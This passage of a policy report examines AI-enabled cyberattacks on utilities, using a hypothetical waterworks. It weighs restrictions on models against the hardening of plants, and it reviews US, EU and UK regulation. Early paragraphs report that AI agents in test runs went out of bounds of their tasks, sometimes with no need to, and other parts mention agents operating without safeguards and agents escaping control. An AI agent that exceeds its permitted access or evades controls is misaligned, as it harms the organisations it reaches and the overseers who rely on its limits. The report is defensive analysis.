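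OpenAI's experience also shows that staff need a rule for responding to an alarm. Under its new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is sensible for a laboratory test, which can wait. Alder Valley could apply the rule to remote access and vendor sessions, but not to its pumps.

Tasks with no permitted solution contributed to two of the incidents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that they had to go beyond the task to solve it. The mistake doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the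 information they needed.

A utility can easily set an agent an impossible task by accident. In the earlier example, the agent's database login had expired, so it lacked the access it needed to finish reconciling the maintenance records. Alder Valley should tell its agents to stop and report when they lack access. It should also raise an alarm when an agent keeps making requests that are refused, because the instruction may not be enough.

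### What these cases cannot show about frequency

These six cases were chosen because they were documented, so they cannot show how often AI agents attack or how often a control works. If a control stops 99 attacks in 100 and only the successful attack makes the news, the public record will contain only the control's one failure. Undiscovered intrusions have the opposite effect, making defences look better than they are.

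A case is also more likely to become public if someone looks for it or has to report it. The Medicare breach became known because OpenAI searched its own records after the Hugging Face attack. The company has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, but few of those incidents have a detailed public account. A British government source quoted in Business Today's *Landmark hit* said the generator was far too small to have a legal duty to report cyber activity. Other small plants may have had similar incidents that never became public.

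Dividing the number of affected organisations by the billions of test and training runs in OpenAI's review would give a tiny figure that means little. One organisation can be the target of many runs, the review can count only what it detects, and many of the runs may have had no useful connection to the outside. AISI's figure of ten runs out of 122 has a clear denominator, but it comes from two cyber ranges with open internet access and the filters off. The Medicare and Hugging Face agents also lacked the usual safeguards, so none of the three incidents shows how often publicly available agents misbehave.

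It is also uncertain how many ordinary attacks involve AI. The attackers who locked American utilities out of their PLCs may have used it without leaving any sign. In Mexico, researchers learned the extent of the AI's role because they recovered the intruder's files. None of the AI attackers in these cases is known to have reached a PLC, which could mean that the plants' defences stopped them or that few have tried.

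## Securing the model or securing the systems around it

In all three cases where AI agents acted outside their instructions, the models lacked some of their usual safeguards. Keeping those safeguards on or closing the connections the agents used might have prevented the intrusions. Hardly anyone opposes doing both, but money and attention are limited, and people disagree about which should come first.

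### What each kind covers

| | Model-side safeguards | System-side safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What they protect | Every target, but only from people and agents using that model | One plant, from any attacker |
| Who has to act | A few AI developers and the governments that oversee them | Tens of thousands of operators and their suppliers |
| How soon they can start | Days for a new filter, longer for new training | Minutes for a password, months for a firewall project, years for new controllers |
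| How they fail | A way round the filter works against every target | Usually one plant at a time, unless many share a product or supplier |

The two kinds of safeguard also have different limits. Model safeguards only stop attackers who use models that have them, while system controls only protect the utilities that adopt them. Suppose that 100 attacks a year on a country's water systems would succeed without any safeguards. If 60% of the attackers use models with safeguards that stop 90% of their attacks, 46 attacks would still succeed. If 30% of utilities also have controls that stop 95% of the attacks on them, about 33 would.

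If capable models without safeguards become so easy to get that only 20% of attackers still use the protected ones, the number of successful attacks rises from 33 to 59, although no utility has changed anything. But for a utility that has the controls, the number that get through rises only from about two to about four of every 100 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

These invented figures probably overstate how well both kinds of safeguard work, because an attacker refused by one model can try another, and one who meets a hardened plant can look for a less protected one. But they explain why a government and a utility might have different priorities. A government can't harden every plant quickly, so securing the models matters a great deal to it. Alder Valley can't influence which model an attacker uses, so it has more reason to focus on its own systems.

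### How much time restricted access buys

An open-weight model is one that anyone can run because its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available to download. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its filters, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who releases the weights permanently loses these options, and that people who have the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Restricting a closed model therefore delays attackers only until an open-weight model matches its capabilities.

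In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. For each of two open-weight models, it found the older closed models that performed about as well. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

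The estimate has several weaknesses. It depends on two models, and AISI considers the evidence from the ranges weaker because there are few ranges. When a model stalled on a range, AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. The lag may also be slightly shorter than measured, since AISI did not tune the open-weight models for best performance.

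More importantly, the lag describes the past, and AISI warns against reading it as a forecast. If the same lag applied to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which greatly advanced the closed frontier in April 2026, open-weight models would have caught up with them between August and November. But a large jump could take longer to copy, or the gap could keep shrinking.

Four to seven months is a short time for patching a plant. Suppose Alder Valley installs patches in one maintenance window a year, and its PLC supplier fixes a flaw on a random date. The chance that the next window falls within four months of the fix is one in three, and the chance that it falls within seven months is 58%. The supplier also needs time to write the fix.

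The delay gained by restricting the newest models protects only targets that older models can't already break into. An attacker doesn't need a frontier model to break into a controller that is on the internet with a default password. The restriction does more for a well-defended refinery, where the attacker would have to find new flaws.

### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can use the delay to give defenders access to a capable model before attackers get a similar one. Policy researchers call this differential access. A developer might offer a low-risk tool to everyone, check the identity of people who want a riskier one, and limit the most dangerous to a few vetted organisations. Even at the strictest level, the aim is to get the capability to some defenders, because a blanket ban would leave them unprepared for attackers who obtain it elsewhere.

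At a congressional hearing in June 2026, subcommittee chairman Andy Ogles said that roughly 50 large companies had already received a model considered too dangerous for public release, so that they could find and fix flaws (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Two days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on early government access to such models. Ogles described the framework as voluntary, but Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) reports that the order requires a 30-day government review before developers share new models with trusted partners.

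Amy Robertson of the defence contractor MITRE told the panel covered by Broadband Breakfast that 30 days might be enough to identify some of the worst problems, but not to prepare defences against them. Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast wanted a public and transparent process for deciding who gets access, since AI companies might otherwise leave out organisations that critical infrastructure depends on. He added that, after access is granted, someone has to run the model, check its findings, decide which matter most and install fixes at scale, and that many organisations can't do this.

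If a restricted model listed 200 possible flaws in Alder Valley's control software, nobody on the utility's staff could tell which were real, and the utility would have to wait for its suppliers to fix most of them. It would also have to protect the list of its own weaknesses. Before such models existed, participants in a workshop described in CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* had found that differences in resources between operators strongly affect who can adopt AI and manage its risks.

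A small utility can still benefit from the restricted model if others use it on the utility's behalf. The firm that makes its PLCs could use the model to search their software for flaws, and one fix would serve every plant that uses those PLCs. A government team or a vetted company could also test utilities' networks and give each utility a short list of connections to close. Only a few organisations would have access to the model, but Alder Valley would get instructions it could follow.

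Several AI developers and security companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed an open letter that calls for giving infrastructure operators advanced AI and fixing high-risk flaws faster, according to IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). The signatories committed no money in the letter. The White House has also announced Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate the sharing of information about flaws, according to Mondaq's *AI, Cybersecurity, And The Expanding Threat Landscape*. Both efforts could help suppliers more than small utilities, whose main difficulty is acting on what they learn.

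### Which should come first

People who prioritise infrastructure resilience argue that attackers mostly use weaknesses operators already know how to fix. According to the NCSC annual report covered in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. Help Net Security reported that the SANS survey on AI threats also found largely the same entry points as the year before, with changes in the speed, scale and stealth of attacks. Closing those routes helps against criminals, foreign states and AI agents, and it doesn't depend on any developer's good behaviour. SC Media's opinion column *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* tells organisations to plan for rapid recovery and not to expect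 AI regulation to protect them.

This position has a poor record. John Strand, the consultant who objected to demands for total isolation, called the recommendations in one recent report "great advice" that the industry had needed 15 or 20 years ago, according to The IT Nerd. Operators who haven't removed default passwords in all that time are unlikely to do so within months just because AI has improved. Reaching even the 40,000 smallest American water systems within seven months would mean finishing nearly 190 a day.

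The main reason for restricting dangerous capability at source is that a few developers can act much faster than tens of thousands of operators, and their restrictions also protect plants that nobody will ever harden. Withholding a model unnecessarily is also easier to reverse than releasing a dangerous one, because a developer can release the model later but can't recall weights it has already released.

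However, a developer's restrictions apply only to its own model. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the panel in June that America's adversaries would have the same technology within months whatever the United States did. Dubber and Lazar argue that states have strong reasons to build AI agents for attacking infrastructure, and to use them before testing them fully, because the threat of such attacks gives them power over other countries. A state that builds its own agent will not add a filter against the attacks it wants to make. Restrictions can also hamper defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse records of the attack on the company.

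Others want to restrict the most capable models now and harden infrastructure during the delay. Dubber and Lazar propose something close to this, though without a strict order. They want governments to keep AI cyber weapons from spreading to rogue actors, to research ways of disabling an agent that has escaped control, and to pay for backups that work without computers. This is the most convincing of the three positions, because restriction works quickly but temporarily and can give protection until the slower, more lasting work of hardening is done.

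Restricting models to buy time for hardening fails if nobody uses the delay. Developers can announce a restriction in a day, and politicians may then feel that they have dealt with the problem while the plants are no more secure. A serious plan would set dates and budgets for the hardening, and would begin with jobs that needn't wait for any restriction, such as taking controllers off the internet.

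Much of the disagreement is about how long restrictions on models will hold and how many plants can improve their security in that time. Restricting the leading models would be far more useful than it is now if open-weight models fell two years behind them. If open-weight models caught up, the restrictions would do little to stop anyone able to run one, and the case for spending on plants first would be very strong.

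### Old equipment, small utilities and vendors

Utilities often know what to fix but can't easily pay for it. Secure versions of the common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, yet many plants don't use them. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors, including water and energy, to find out why. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026) reports that upgrading a component to communicate securely can cost as much as the original component, sometimes plus a licence fee. Operators also have to train staff and manage certificates. Many preferred to spend the money on segmentation and monitoring, whose costs they found easier to predict and justify.

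That is a reasonable choice for an old plant, and a gateway in front of Alder Valley's dosing PLC follows the same logic. But many security costs don't shrink with the size of the town. If a gateway, a firewall and the work of installing them cost $60,000, Alder Valley would pay $1 for each person it serves. A utility serving 1,000 people would pay $60 a head for the same project. (The figures are illustrative, and a very small plant may need less equipment.)

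The costs and the risks also fall on different people. Alder Valley pays for the gateway, but the town would suffer most of the harm from not having one. The dosing vendor saves a trip each time its technician logs in remotely, while the utility bears the risk. Neither the utility nor the vendor has enough reason to spend as much as the whole town would want.

Alder Valley would find it hard to refuse a vendor that made remote access a condition of support. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* reports that 58% of respondents to the SANS survey of industrial security said they would be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared. Only 20% had a fully working programme for managing risks from outside firms. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) adds that 10% could carry on indefinitely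 without that vendor.

Utilities have more bargaining power when they buy together. A group could require vendors to provide remote support only through the customer's own jump host, in booked sessions, with a separate account for each technician. In June 2026, NIST published three designs for remote access to waterworks, meant for utilities of different capacities. An opinion article in Eurasia Review notes that the designs use products already on the market. It also suggests testing equipment before buying it, and the vendor would have to show what happens when an attacker takes over the engineering workstation or when the security gateway fails.

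AI products make it harder to say who is responsible, because an AI control system usually combines an AI platform, a cloud host and the automation vendor's equipment. According to Help Net Security, the SANS report on AI threats found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands to the plant. The contract should therefore require one firm to state in writing whether it can.

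These safeguards still need funding. In HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*, Dragos's chief executive says that American power companies must secure their OT, that they recover the cost through electricity bills, and that this has raised standards across the country. His company sells OT security, so it benefits from such rules. The arrangement would be harder to copy in the water sector, where a small town has few customers to share the cost. For the smallest systems, grants or a shared regional security team would probably work better than higher water charges.

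### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

Much of the advice described so far is voluntary. The legal duties of a waterworks like Alder Valley would depend heavily on where it was.

| Place | Main binding rules | Effect on a waterworks serving 60,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2018 law on water systems serving more than 3,300 people; separate security standards for the high-voltage grid | It has to assess its risks and write an emergency plan, but the law prescribes no particular controls |
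| European Union | The NIS2 Directive, which requires security measures and incident reports from medium-sized and large organisations in vital sectors | Probably covered, depending on its size and national law |
| United Kingdom | The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which cover water suppliers serving at least 200,000 people | Below the threshold |

**United States.** The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to go further in 2023 by telling states to check cyber security when they inspected water systems. The Cipher Brief's *The Urgent Cyber Threat That Few in Washington Understand* recounts how the water industry and several Republican-led states defeated the measure. Experts also doubted that the agency had enough staff to support tens of thousands of utilities. Any new rule would raise the same staffing problem, since somebody has to check whether utilities comply.

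The rules for reporting incidents are also unsettled. A 2022 law requires CISA to make operators report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the duty depends on a final rule, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule. In November 2026, the president's AI task force was still discussing how to encourage operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats was due to expire the following month, and companies might become more reluctant to warn one another if it lapsed.

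The revised NIST guide won't bind private or local operators either. NIST began the revision in January 2026 to include lessons learned, match its other guidance and respond to new threats, according to NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). It published a full draft on 21 September and took comments until 30 November. The Eurasia Review article urged operators to use their comments to document which old devices can't enforce modern controls and which substitutes work. Those comments would address part of Strand's complaint that people write standards without understanding old plants.

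Voluntary guidance can still have legal force after an accident. Crowell & Moring expect that CI Fortify, CISA's isolation programme, will lead regulators, insurers and courts to hold operators to a higher standard. This gives a large company a reason to act, but a small utility without a lawyer may learn of the standard only when an insurer disputes its claim.

**European Union.** Under NIS2, the most important organisations can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, and many were late. A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to manufacturers. As adopted in 2024, it requires them to report flaws that attackers are exploiting from September 2026, and to meet most of its security requirements from December 2027. This moves some of the cost to the firms best placed to fix a product, but most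 of the requirements don't apply to controllers already in service, so a European Alder Valley would benefit only as it replaced its equipment.

The UK's 2018 regulations set thresholds that exclude many smaller operators, including the generator that stopped for four days in July 2026. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend the rules to large data centres and to firms that manage other organisations' IT, and would let regulators designate critical suppliers. Covering suppliers matters because one vendor's login may give access to many plants. Other British measures remain advisory, including the NCSC-led principles for connecting operational technology described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks*.

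Regulation does seem to affect security budgets. In a survey of 600 security professionals in British infrastructure organisations, 35% named regulation as the main reason for their security spending, up from 26% in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*. But only 46% said they complied with the NCSC scheme the survey asked about. Bridewell, the security firm that commissioned the survey, sells help with these problems. Even if the results are accurate, they show that regulation can increase spending without ensuring that organisations do the required work.

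### What the industry coalition wants

In October 2026 the Operational Technology (OT) Cybersecurity Coalition, an American industry group, asked CISA for a binding directive on OT in federal civilian agencies, which use it in more than 8,000 government-managed buildings. The directive would set minimum practices for inventories, segmentation, remote access and recovery. According to Infosecurity Magazine, John Gallagher of the security vendor Viakoo objected that the proposal left out patching and firmware updates. Private and local operators wouldn't have to comply, but the coalition expects them to learn from the directive what the government considers good practice. The directive could also influence suppliers, who may prefer to sell one secure product to everybody.

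*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, the OT Cyber Coalition's November report, covers more than federal buildings and argues that keeping services running should become a central aim of American AI policy. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI-enabled defences and resilience during disruption. According to The IT Nerd, these include stronger requirements for products to be secure by design, protection for old equipment that nobody can patch, and more money for operators who lack it.

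The coalition represents companies that would profit from much of this spending, and roundtables can't measure how well a control works. Still, the combination of duties for manufacturers and money for poor utilities addresses the right problem. If a binding rule came without funding, a small town might have to choose between paying a fine and giving up a new pump to comply. The rule is also needed because utilities could otherwise spend the money on monitoring software and leave their controllers on the internet.

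A workable minimum standard for small utilities would be short enough for an inspector to check in a day. It could ban PLCs that anyone can reach from the internet, ban default passwords, and require one disconnection drill a year. Regulators could add requirements for larger plants, and for new equipment as utilities buy it. The minimum standard would not stop an attacker as capable as the models that solved Zero Energy, but many plants could meet it within the few months of delay that restricting access to such models may provide.
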